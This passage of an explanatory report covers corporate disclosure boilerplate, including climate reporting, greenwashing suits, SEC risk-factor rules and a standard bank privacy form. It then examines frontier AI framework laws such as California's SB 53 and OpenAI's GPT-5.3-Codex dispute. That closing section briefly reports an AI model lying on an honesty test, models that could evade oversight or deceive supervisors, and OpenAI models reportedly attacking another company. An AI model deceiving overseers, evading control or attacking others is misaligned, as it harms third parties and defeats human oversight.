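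These results show that companies covered more of the required subjects, but not that they became more specific, since a generic sentence naming the responsible committee is enough for a "yes". In Britain, *Disclosure Dynamism* (González Cortés, Lodh and colleagues, 2025) found that companies in the FTSE 100, the largest on the London market, made more climate claims between 2016 and 2023, and that these claims took up a larger share of their reports. The study likewise counted the claims without measuring how specific they were.

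*Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity* (Bax, Paterlini and Valentini, 2026) compared the cheap-talk index for the EURO STOXX 50, a group of large eurozone companies, before and after the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) took effect for the 2024 financial year. The median index rose from 0.550 to 0.592, so a typical company's commitments became slightly vaguer. Companies did, however, seem more willing to discuss bad news. Before the directive, the median company wrote about three sentences on climate opportunities for every two on climate risks, and afterwards it wrote roughly equal numbers.

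The reports also grew longer, as Japan's risk disclosures did, so companies may have made as many specific promises as before. Bax and colleagues had only one year of data under the directive and no comparison group, and they acknowledge that legal caution, standard templates or wider economic changes could explain the rise. Still, none of the British, New Zealand or EU results show that a mandate made climate promises more specific.

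The best counterexample comes from financial statements, which auditors check. *Climate disclosure in financial statements* reports that climate information in these statements matches companies' actual exposure more closely than the largely voluntary, unenforced disclosures made elsewhere, and seems to displace empty claims. A company that records a loss on a coal plant has to put a figure on it, and an auditor will ask where the figure came from. Requiring a number and having an outsider check it may matter more than making reporting compulsory.

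### Mandates after 2024

Several governments have since pulled back. The SEC put its climate disclosure rules on hold in 2024 and dismantled the task force that had pursued greenwashing, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Disclosure, Greenwashing, and the Future of ESG Litigation* (2024). It later stopped defending the rules, and in 2026 it opened a consultation on climate disclosure. By December 2025, the EU was working to scale back its mandatory sustainability reporting, and California's climate-risk law, SB 261, was temporarily blocked, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Climate-Related Financial Impact Disclosures Relevant to Equity Markets?* (2025).

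Elsewhere, regulators are replacing the task force's recommendations with the ISSB's standards. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed in 2026 that listed companies move to compulsory reporting under a UK version of the ISSB's climate standard (*Aligning listed issuers' sustainability disclosures with international standards*). Companies representing at least 40 percent of the world's stock market value will probably have to report under ISSB standards eventually. Where reporting remains voluntary, a company that fears a lawsuit can leave out whatever seems risky to disclose.

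### Lawsuits and silence

Vague climate promises carry little legal risk for companies. Trellis' *Can ESG disclosures get you sued* (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance) reports that suits over vague or aspirational statements have typically failed because courts held that reasonable investors wouldn't rely on them. Precise statements about the past are riskier because they can be checked.

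*Litigation Risk and Environmental Disclosure Decisions* (Robinson, Skinner and Wang, 2023) tests whether companies act on this difference. It identifies seven US lawsuits over environmental disclosures, including one against the coffee company Keurig for misrepresentation and one against Exxon for an omission. For the two years before and the two years after each suit, it compares companies in the target's narrow industry with others in the same broad sector. Lawyers in the target's own industry would presumably have been more alarmed by the suit than those elsewhere in the sector.

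After a lawsuit over environmental disclosure, companies in the defendant's industry talked relatively more about the future and less about the past in their calls with investors. They also became more likely to publish emissions targets and less likely to publish their past emissions. Their actual emissions didn't change, and they showed no similar reaction to environmental lawsuits that weren't about disclosure. The published version, *Does Litigation Risk Shape Environmental Disclosure Decisions?* (Robinson, Skinner and Wang, 2025), reports mixed evidence on whether companies said less overall, but robust evidence of the shift towards the future.

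This evidence comes from only seven lawsuits, and something else that happened in those industries at the same time may explain the change. Even so, it is some of the most direct evidence that fear of liability changes what companies write, because it compares exposed companies with similar companies that were not exposed. The change differs somewhat from what the simple hypothesis predicts. "We will cut emissions by 40 percent by 2050" is specific, so it would lower a company's cheap-talk index, but nobody can prove it false for decades. A company could therefore improve its score by replacing checkable facts with distant targets. A rule that requires companies to report last year's emissions would prevent this.

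Some greenwashing cases directly lead companies to say less. The meat producer Tyson settled a suit over its environmental claims by agreeing to limit similar claims for five years and to back any future ones with verifiable evidence and expert analysis. Ropes & Gray's *Greenwashing Litigation Trends Update* (2026) notes that Tyson paid nothing.

Canada amended its Competition Act in 2024 to require companies to back certain environmental claims with internationally recognized methods, and to let private parties bring cases from June 2025. Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies already under investigation for its net-zero advertising, responded to the prospect of penalties by emptying its website and social media accounts, according to CQDE's *Environmental and health groups welcome new rules to clamp down on greenwashing*. The campaigners saw this as a success. Norton Rose Fulbright's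 *Bill C-15 proposes amendments to Competition Act* reported that, months after the private right took effect, nobody had used it to bring a greenwashing case. In March 2026 Canada dropped the requirement for recognized methods and narrowed the private right, according to Osler's *Further amendments to the environmental claims provisions of the Competition Act* (2026).

People in the field call this kind of silence "greenhushing". Trellis describes it as a well-documented effect of lawsuits, but also says that companies stay quiet to avoid political attacks, which makes the effect of liability hard to isolate. Nearly 300 US companies that published sustainability reports in 2024 didn't publish one in 2025, according to SustainabilityHQ's *A Reporting Paradox*. Likely reasons include fear of greenwashing suits, weaker investor pressure, and legal threats against the organizations that set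 voluntary standards. The decline was concentrated among small and medium-sized companies. Most of the S&P 500 kept publishing, and some of the missing reports may only be late.

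## What regulators have tried against boilerplate

Regulators have mostly tried to get rid of boilerplate by telling companies how to write, without changing the legal reasons for writing vaguely. A few attempts changed what companies have to fill in, and in 2026 the SEC's chair suggested changing what investors can sue over. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these attempts well, but have hardly studied others.

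### Plain-English rules

The SEC's 1998 rule made companies write the cover page, summary and risk factors of a prospectus in plain English. That meant short sentences, everyday words, the active voice, tables or lists for complicated material, and no legal jargon or multiple negatives. The SEC also published a handbook with a preface by the investor Warren Buffett, who advised drafters to imagine writing to his sisters, who are intelligent but not experts in accounting. When the SEC made risk factors compulsory in annual reports, it applied the same principles to them.

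Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Regulation and Financial Disclosure*, scored filings on the style features the SEC had named and found that the rule measurably changed how companies wrote. The improvement in annual reports was brief, as the Fog scores from Dyer and colleagues showed.

A company can also follow the rule perfectly and tell investors nothing. The first valve maker's lawyers could replace their stock warning with this:

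> Accidents and bad weather could stop our work and cost us money.

The sentence has a Fog score of about 8, so it rates as more readable than the account of the Dayton fire, which scores 10, but its specificity is zero.

In an experiment reported in *Processing Fluency and Investors' Reactions to Disclosure Readability* (Rennekamp, 2012), small investors reacted more strongly to a readable disclosure than to a hard-to-read one with the same news. They valued the company higher when the news was good and lower when it was bad, apparently because text that is easy to read feels more reliable. This effect is useful when a disclosure is informative, but a plain-writing rule may also give readers unwarranted confidence in a warning that tells them nothing.

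### Page thresholds and headings

In 2019 the SEC proposed changing the format of the risk section. Its proposal, *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105*, covered three disclosure requirements that had not been significantly revised in more than 30 years. The final rule, adopted in August 2020, requires companies to group their risk factors under headings and put generic ones last. If the section runs over 15 pages, the company must also add a summary of no more than two pages.

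Regulators hoped companies would cut their lists of risks to avoid writing the summary. Some did, but many more kept the long list and added a summary on top, according to Atkins in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*. Citing a December 2021 study by researchers at Deloitte and the University of Southern California, he added that many large companies' risk sections grew after the change.

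A lawyer can write a two-page summary in a few hours, but deleting five pages of warnings could remove the one that would have won a lawsuit. The 2020 rule gave lawyers no new protection for leaving anything out. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Eyes More Limited Corporate Risk Reporting* (2025) quotes Atkins complaining that risk-averse lawyers "dump the kitchen sink in".

The threshold was also too high to affect a typical large company. The average S&P 500 company was more than two pages below it in 2020 and still below it in 2024.

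Another part of the amendment may have worked against the goal. The SEC wanted companies to concentrate on what matters to investors, so it changed the required disclosure from the "most significant" risks to "material" risks. A company with forty material risks could previously have argued that only ten were among the most significant, but under the new wording it must list all forty.

The separate heading for generic risks helps readers, who can skip that part, but drafters have a reason to avoid it. A company that files a warning under "general risk factors" has conceded that the warning isn't specific to its business, which would be awkward if it later had to persuade a judge that the warning was meaningful.

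In comments to the SEC in 2026, some companies suggested a firmer version of the same idea, a page limit that would force them to put the top issues first, according to Bloomberg Government. Companies couldn't satisfy a page limit by adding text, as they can with the 2020 threshold. But they would want assurance that investors couldn't sue if they cut a warning to fit the limit and the problem then occurred. Without that assurance, lawyers would probably fill the permitted pages with the broadest warnings they could write.

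### Ranked risks in European prospectuses

Under the European Union's prospectus rules, which took effect in July 2019, a prospectus may include only risks that are specific to the company or its securities and material to an investor's decision. The company must judge each risk by its likelihood and the damage it would do, sort the risks into a few categories, and put the most material ones first in each. The summary at the front can list no more than 15 risks. An objection to generic risk factors that serve only as disclaimers was originally in the regulation's preamble, and a 2024 amendment moved it into the binding text.

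The main difference from the American rule is that a national regulator has to approve a European prospectus before the company can publish it, whereas an SEC letter about an annual report arrives after investors have received the report. Under guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority, officials should challenge a risk factor if they can't see how it is specific to the company. A drafter who writes "natural disasters could harm our business" may therefore have to fix the sentence before the company can sell its shares.

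Indirect evidence supports having companies rank their risks. Lyle and colleagues found that changes in US risk factors were most informative when a warning moved a long way up or down the list, even though American companies don't have to rank their risks. This suggests that investors would learn more if companies had to justify the order.

Ranking can expose a company to legal claims, however. If the valve maker ranks the loss of Harlan Steel eleventh and Harlan Steel then closes, investors can argue that the company misled them about how serious the danger was. An unranked list doesn't indicate how serious each risk is. A company can limit the problem by defining its categories so narrowly that each contains only two or three risks, which leaves little to rank.

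The effect of the EU rules on specificity is hard to measure. The rules applied to every prospectus from the same date, and the pandemic began about eight months later, giving companies new risks to describe regardless of the rules. The same companies' annual reports, which the rules don't cover, could serve as a comparison. If a company's prospectus became more specific after 2019 and its annual report didn't, the rules would be a likely cause.

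### Letters from reviewers

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires SEC staff to review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. If they find a warning too generic, they can write to the company, which has to answer. The SEC later publishes the exchange, so a letter to one company can influence others.

In *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) studied how companies that hadn't received a comment letter responded when the SEC commented on another company's risk factors. These companies changed their own risk sections more in the following year if the letter had gone to the industry leader or a close rival, or if many companies in the industry had received one.

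The effect on companies that received no letter matters because few companies receive one about their risk factors in any one year. But staff tend to comment on industries where something is going wrong, and companies in those industries might have revised their warnings anyway. It is also easier to measure how much a company changed its warnings than whether they improved. Some companies may have copied a competitor's approved paragraph, since standardized wording draws slightly fewer letters.

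In May 2026 the SEC proposed making its staff's comment letters harder to ignore. Only larger companies now have to tell investors about material staff comments that remain unresolved. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) would extend this duty to every company with an unresolved comment received at least 180 days before the end of its financial year. Britain's FRC depends even more on publicity, since its annual reviews and its 2026 guidance on explanations have little legal force.

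### A standard form for banks' privacy notices

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires US banks and other financial companies to tell customers how they share personal information. Regulators at first offered sample clauses for these privacy notices, and a bank that used them correctly was protected from a charge that its notice was inadequate. Banks used the clauses, and the regulators' own wording became boilerplate. Customers received pages of statements that the bank may disclose nonpublic personal information to nonaffiliated third parties as permitted by law.

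In 2006 Congress told the regulators to produce a form that people could understand. They had already hired a consulting firm, Kleimann Communication Group, which developed a prototype by watching consumers try to use successive drafts. The centerpiece of the final form, published in 2009, is a table. Its seven rows list reasons for sharing information, such as marketing by outside companies. For each reason, the bank must answer two questions:

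| Reasons we can share your personal information | Does the bank share? | Can you limit this sharing? |
|---|---|---|
| For our marketing purposes | Yes | No |
| For nonaffiliates to market to you | No | We don't share |

(The answers in these two rows are invented.) *Consumer Comprehension of Financial Privacy Notices* (Levy and Hastak, 2008) tested the table on about a thousand people in shopping malls, comparing it with a prose version, a notice assembled from the old sample clauses and a notice that a bank was using. People who saw the table generally did best at working out how banks differed in what they shared. Few disclosure rules are tested like this before they take effect.

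The regulators then moved the legal protection from the sample clauses to the form. A bank that uses the form correctly now meets its duty to describe its data sharing. The form is optional, but banks adopted it widely. The protection covers the design of the notice, but not the truth of the answers, so a bank that writes "No" and shares the data anyway can still face a deception case.

Asking every institution the same questions also made it possible to compare their answers with software. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of U.S. Financial Institutions' Standardized Privacy Notices* (Cranor, Leon and Ur, 2016) did this for 6,191 institutions, which would have taken an enormous amount of reading if the policies had been in prose. Practices varied a lot, even among institutions of the same type, and large institutions shared more data than small ones. Some notices contradicted themselves, and others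 showed that the institution didn't let customers limit sharing where the law required it to.

The form is almost entirely boilerplate by the phrase-counting measures described earlier, because nearly every word in it appears in thousands of other notices. Yet a customer can learn more from its two columns of "Yes" and "No" than from several pages written specially for one bank. The form works because regulators standardized the questions and left companies no room for vague answers.

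A yes-or-no form depends on knowing the right questions in advance. Banks share data for a limited number of reasons that don't change much, so a form can list them. A similar table of business risks would be much less useful, because almost every company would answer "Yes" to "Could you lose an important customer?" The bank form also omits any practice that its designers didn't think to include.

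### Numbers that outsiders can check

Regulators can also require figures. In 1997 the SEC began requiring companies to quantify their market risk, the risk of losses from changes in interest rates, exchange rates or commodity prices. A company may present the figures in a table, estimate the effect of a given change in rates or prices, or report its value at risk, a loss it expects to exceed only on a small percentage of days. A company with $50 million of floating-rate debt might report that a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would cost it $500,000 a year.

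Linsmeier, Thornton and colleagues (2002) found in *The Effect of Mandated Market Risk Disclosures on Trading Volume Sensitivity* that after companies published these figures, trading in their shares became less sensitive to movements in the relevant rates and prices. Investors had apparently been trading on their disagreements about how much a movement would hurt each company, and the figures reduced those disagreements. Jorion (2002) found in *How Informative Are Value-at-Risk Disclosures?* that the value-at-risk figures published by eight US banks helped predict how much their trading revenue would later vary.

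Companies can still be cautious when they disclose numbers. In *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) counted how often the six largest Canadian banks lost more than the figure they had disclosed. The figure was supposed to hold on 99 percent of days, so the banks should have exceeded it about 74 times across 7,354 trading days, but they exceeded it only twice. The banks seem to have padded their figures, much as a company might promise to install patches within 90 days when it could do so in a week. But anyone could detect the padding by counting, which isn't possible with a sentence such as "we may incur significant trading losses".

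A badly designed number can confuse readers as much as bad prose. Atkins's example is the rule requiring companies to compare executives' pay with the company's performance. A panelist at an SEC roundtable called the required figure "a very complex calculation" that is hard to produce and interpret, and a commenter said that companies have to publish further explanations to clear up the confusion. The market-risk figures are hard to compare across companies because each company can choose among three methods.

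A useful requirement would therefore define how to calculate the number. It would also cover something that has already happened, so that companies can't report distant targets instead, as some did with emissions.

### A shared list of risks and a new safe harbor

None of these tools changes a company's legal exposure much, except the bank form, which comes with legal protection. In his February 2026 speech, Atkins said that the right reform depends on what risk factors are for.

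He suggested taking general risks out of annual reports, so that the remaining ones would tell investors "what keeps management up at night". The SEC, or the company itself, would maintain a separate list of risks that apply to most companies, such as new legislation, geopolitical conflict and natural disasters. These would serve as the "general terms and conditions" of investing. A company could refer to the list and use its annual report for risks specific to its business.

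If companies write risk factors mainly as a defence against lawsuits, SEC Chair Paul Atkins preferred to change their liability. He suggested that the SEC could adopt a rule that a company doesn't commit a material omission by failing to disclose the effects of publicized events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies. He left open whether the rule would apply to some or all of the anti-fraud rules. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether the idea could mean softer enforcement. The existing safe harbor for forecasts limits only private lawsuits, so Atkins's rule would go further if it also bound the SEC.

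The second idea addresses a real cause of long lists, the fear of leaving out a material risk. But it wouldn't replace the protection that warnings already give to forecasts. If the valve maker forecasts $90 million in sales and drops its warning about trade wars, the new rule would protect it from a complaint about the missing warning. But it would have one fewer defence if a trade war made the forecast wrong, so careful lawyers would keep the warning. Atkins didn't say whether a reference to the shared list would count as a meaningful warning, and whether either idea shortened the lists would largely depend on that.

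The rule could also lead companies to cut useful text. Suppose a trade war raises metal prices for most manufacturers, but the valve maker has to stop production because it has only one supplier for its special alloy. Since the trade war is public and affects most companies, the valve maker could, under a broad reading of the rule, leave out its own unusual exposure, which investors would most want to know about.

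### Replies from companies and investors

Companies mostly supported reducing their liability. The US Chamber of Commerce endorsed a safe harbor for events that would affect most companies and wanted companies to be able to highlight a smaller set of important risks, according to Bloomberg Government. Others asked to drop the summary that the 2020 rule introduced. The stock exchange operator Nasdaq wanted the SEC to state that risk factors are only about the future, which would help companies defend themselves if a listed risk turned out to have already happened.

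Nasdaq's suggestion could make disclosures less informative by weakening the effect of the Peloton, Funko and Facebook rulings. A company that suffered a data breach last year could go back to writing that a breach "could" occur.

Investors defended their right to sue. The New York City Comptroller's Office argued that "Liability drives reliability" and that "Concealment generates litigation, while robust disclosure prevents it." Etica Funds said its trust in the system would fall sharply if it couldn't be confident that disclosures were accurate. As You Sow, which represents shareholders on social and environmental issues, argued that companies aren't always the best judges of what matters, and that information a company thinks irrelevant can become material later.

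The Comptroller's argument applies to false statements but not to empty ones, which are still reliable. The companies' argument is also incomplete, because removing the penalty for leaving out general risks may cut some pages but gives nobody a reason to name Harlan Steel.

The Californian pension fund CalPERS agreed with companies that boilerplate written out of fear of litigation doesn't serve investors, but it opposed using a general list of risks in place of company-specific disclosure. The Massachusetts pension manager MassPRIM objected that investors would find it hard to assemble a company's risks if they had to look in several places. It suggested that companies ask their long-term investors which risks they are watching, which would require no new rule.

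Jasmine Wang, who teaches commerce at the University of Virginia, told Bloomberg Government that changes to disclosure and to litigation "have to basically go hand-in-hand". The 2020 amendments changed disclosure rules but not litigation, and their disappointing results support her view.

### What the SEC has proposed since

The SEC has not yet formally proposed either of Atkins's ideas. He opened a review of all the main disclosure requirements in January, and Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) lists a proposal called "Rationalization of Disclosure Practices" for October 2026. The law firm Hunton, in *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*, thought it might cover risk factors. The SEC did not issue that proposal in October, and its November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), concerns pay. As of early December 2026, the SEC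 had not proposed rewriting the risk-factor rule.

The May 2026 proposal could nevertheless affect risk factors more than anything Atkins described, because it would let most companies leave them out. Smaller companies can already omit the section from their annual and quarterly reports. The proposal would extend this and other exemptions to every company whose publicly held shares are worth less than $2 billion, and to every company in its first five years of reporting. The share of companies allowed to disclose less would rise from about 44 percent to 81 percent. The SEC says these companies make up only about 6.5 percent of the market by value, and that it knows of no significant complaints about the reduced disclosures smaller companies already make.

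Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a letter to the SEC that many of the newly exempt companies are not small. The energy equipment maker GE Vernova, with publicly held shares worth $144 billion, would qualify for the exemption because it separated from General Electric less than five years ago. Reddit, at $21 billion, would also qualify. He also rejected the comparison with total market value because it treats investors as if they owned the whole market, while disclosure law has always been based on what matters to someone making a decision about a single company.

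The exemption is poorly targeted as a cure for boilerplate. Companies with stable share prices had the most generic risk text, and they tend to be large, established businesses that would still have to write the section. The proposal would also exempt the 81 percent from reporting market-risk figures, which are better supported by evidence than most of the prose.

Many exempt companies would probably keep writing risk factors because they would still want warnings to protect their forecasts. Perry, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*, wonder whether some will do so to satisfy investors. If the SEC adopts the rule, researchers could compare companies just above the $2 billion line with companies just below it. Both groups could be sued over their warnings, but only the companies above the line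 would have to write them. The comparison would help separate the effect of the requirement from that of liability, which the research on the 2005 rule couldn't do.

### How strong the evidence is for each tool

The standard form has the best evidence. Researchers tested it on readers against realistic alternatives, and later work showed that outsiders could use it to compare thousands of institutions and catch some breaking the law. But it may not work for subjects where regulators can't list the questions in advance.

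Requiring companies to report numbers comes second. Studies have linked these numbers to investors' behavior and to what later happened to the companies, but most of the evidence comes from finance, where people already agreed on what to measure.

Comment letters rank third. They lead companies to revise their text, including companies that never received one, but there is less evidence that the revisions give investors more information. Plain-English rules rank below them because their effect on annual reports faded within a few years, and because a sentence can be plain and still uninformative.

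The measured results of the 2020 format rules are poor. The European version is better designed because an official can refuse a generic warning before publication, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Reducing liability for omitted general risks ranks last because nobody has tried it in this form. The closest precedents are discouraging. British companies wrote boilerplate under very light liability, and in a study mentioned earlier, American companies published fewer forecasts after their risk of being sued fell.

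## Frontier AI framework laws and their first year

California became the first US state with a law aimed specifically at frontier AI when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Within six weeks, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating its own safety framework, in a dispute over the meaning of one row in a table.

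### Who must publish a framework

SB 53 (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall only on large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

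The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

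A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting thresholds for when a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and checking models against them;
- applying safeguards based on those checks;
- reviewing the checks and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
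- using outside assessors;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased models from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure its staff carry all this out;
- managing risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

### Changes, redactions and penalties

A developer can change its framework at any time and must review it at least once a year. After a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law doesn't define "material" or specify what a justification must contain, so a developer could drop a commitment and explain only that its thinking had changed.

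A developer may also redact the published text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

A separate rule bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption doesn't protect a developer that fails to do what it promised in its framework, even if the failure was an honest mistake.

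The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The law doesn't explain how to count violations. If a developer promises to test every model and skips the test on five of them, it might owe up to $1 million or up to $5 million. Outsiders couldn't see many breaches, so the law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

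### What "describes how" compels

A developer might write, "We may engage third parties to evaluate our models where appropriate." This arguably describes its approach to outside assessors, and the law doesn't require it to hire any. The developer must also describe how it sets thresholds, but the law doesn't specify where a threshold should be or whether it needs a number.

OpenAI's wording is close to this invented example. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the law, says that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", a commitment it could hardly violate.

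The phrase does require a developer to write something on every subject. A framework that doesn't mention protecting models from theft is incomplete, and anyone who reads it can see the gap. The developer must then comply with whatever it has chosen to write, so it can lower its risk by promising less, as in the FTC's deception cases.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and not violate it. He thinks this sets a very low minimum standard. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the lack of specific requirements is a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good standards, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's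 monitoring.

The law is more demanding about individual models. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its framework. These are mostly facts about what has already happened. A developer that used no outside evaluators, for example, would have to say so. But the report only has to contain summaries, so the developer still has considerable freedom to choose how much detail to give.

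### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Like California's law, the act requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. As signed, it differs mainly in enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days, repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million, and a new office inside the state's financial regulator oversees developers. The act was scheduled to take effect on January 1, 2027, so it has no track record yet. Gallagher notes that the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

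The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. Companies that sign the code must give their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The main reader is therefore a regulator, and the public may see less. For example, OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a "publicly available summary" of the framework it maintains for the EU.

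The Code is also stricter about revisions. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, send the AI Office each update within five business days, and attach a changelog that states how and why the text changed. California requires only the reason for the change. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began.

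### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, a safety report for its new coding model. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out.

The consequences of that label are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main account of how it handles severe risks. A table gives the threshold for each kind of capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards it calls for. These are the relevant parts of the row for High cybersecurity:

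| Column | What it says |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model removes existing bottlenecks to hacking on a large scale |
| Risk | It could increase the number of cyberattacks. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls could also undermine its ability to manage every other risk |
| Safeguards | Among others, safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |

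Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Safeguards against misalignment are meant to catch a model that works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the people who supervise it.

The Midas Project said that the High label required these safeguards and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. The group argued that OpenAI had probably broken SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

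OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. It had said so in a note in the safety report, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

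OpenAI needed this argument because its existing protections were limited. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but reviewing it only afterward. The safety report conceded that such monitoring didn't prevent harm well enough to support a formal safeguards report on internal deployment, and said that OpenAI had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company couldn't be sure that the new model lacked long-range autonomy.

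The Midas Project's reading is more natural. The requirement in the safeguards column is unconditional, and the words "in conjunction with" appear only in the column that explains the risk. Another table in the same framework already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category. If the cybersecurity row also depended on long-range autonomy, it would add little to that rule. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, likewise wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

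Still, OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, because the misalignment safeguards seem to address the second risk in the row, which does depend on autonomy. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written in April 2025 by someone with no stake in the dispute, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but added "probably".

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Outside experts questioned the same safeguards again in July, after OpenAI's models attacked another company, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

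### What the dispute teaches a drafter

If the Midas Project is right, a framework means what an ordinary reader would take it to mean when the developer releases a model, and a later explanation doesn't change that. A careful drafter would then put every condition next to the requirement it limits. The wording "We require these safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy" would have been more precise than the original and avoided the dispute. The drafter would also need to say how the company tests for long-range autonomy, or there would be a dispute over whether a model has it.

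OpenAI's position gives drafters a different incentive. Unclear wording benefits a developer that can resolve ambiguities in its own favor on the day it releases a model, because it can decide what a rule means once it knows what compliance would involve. SB 53 doesn't clearly settle whether a developer may do this. A note that adds a condition to a requirement looks a lot like a material modification, for which the developer should publish a modified framework and a justification, but a company can say it is only explaining what the text always meant.

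Under either approach, the safest framework for a developer is one that doesn't tie safeguards to thresholds. OpenAI could be accused of breaking its commitment only because its framework named a level and the safeguards required at that level. Nobody could have accused it of breaking a promise to apply "appropriate safeguards to capable models".

Gallagher describes two other cases that show how much the wording matters. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI published a framework under which it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. About a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a coding model, but because the framework stated a number, anyone could see that the model had exceeded it.

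In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 the company updated a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later said that it had carried out additional ones. Whether Google broke its promise is hard to establish because people can disagree about what counts as "material".

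### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded to the new laws by writing a second framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It has also kept its older and better-known *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it now calls a "voluntary framework". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under SB 53, while the *Preparedness Framework* describes practices that may go beyond what the law requires.

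OpenAI's two documents can be compared directly:

| Subject | *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model that removes bottlenecks to hacking | Lists the safeguards required at this level | Gives nearly the same definition, but attaches no particular safeguards |
| The most dangerous level of hacking or biological capability | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Has no rule to halt development. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
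| Loss of human control | Treats long-range autonomy and evasion of safeguards as subjects for research | Defines three levels, most of which it calls "exploratory" |

OpenAI's legal document covers more subjects, including the manipulation of public opinion, and commits the company to publishing a changelog within 30 days of a material update. But it no longer ties a required response to a level of cybersecurity capability, the link that caused the trouble in February. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" mitigations to keep risk at an acceptable level.

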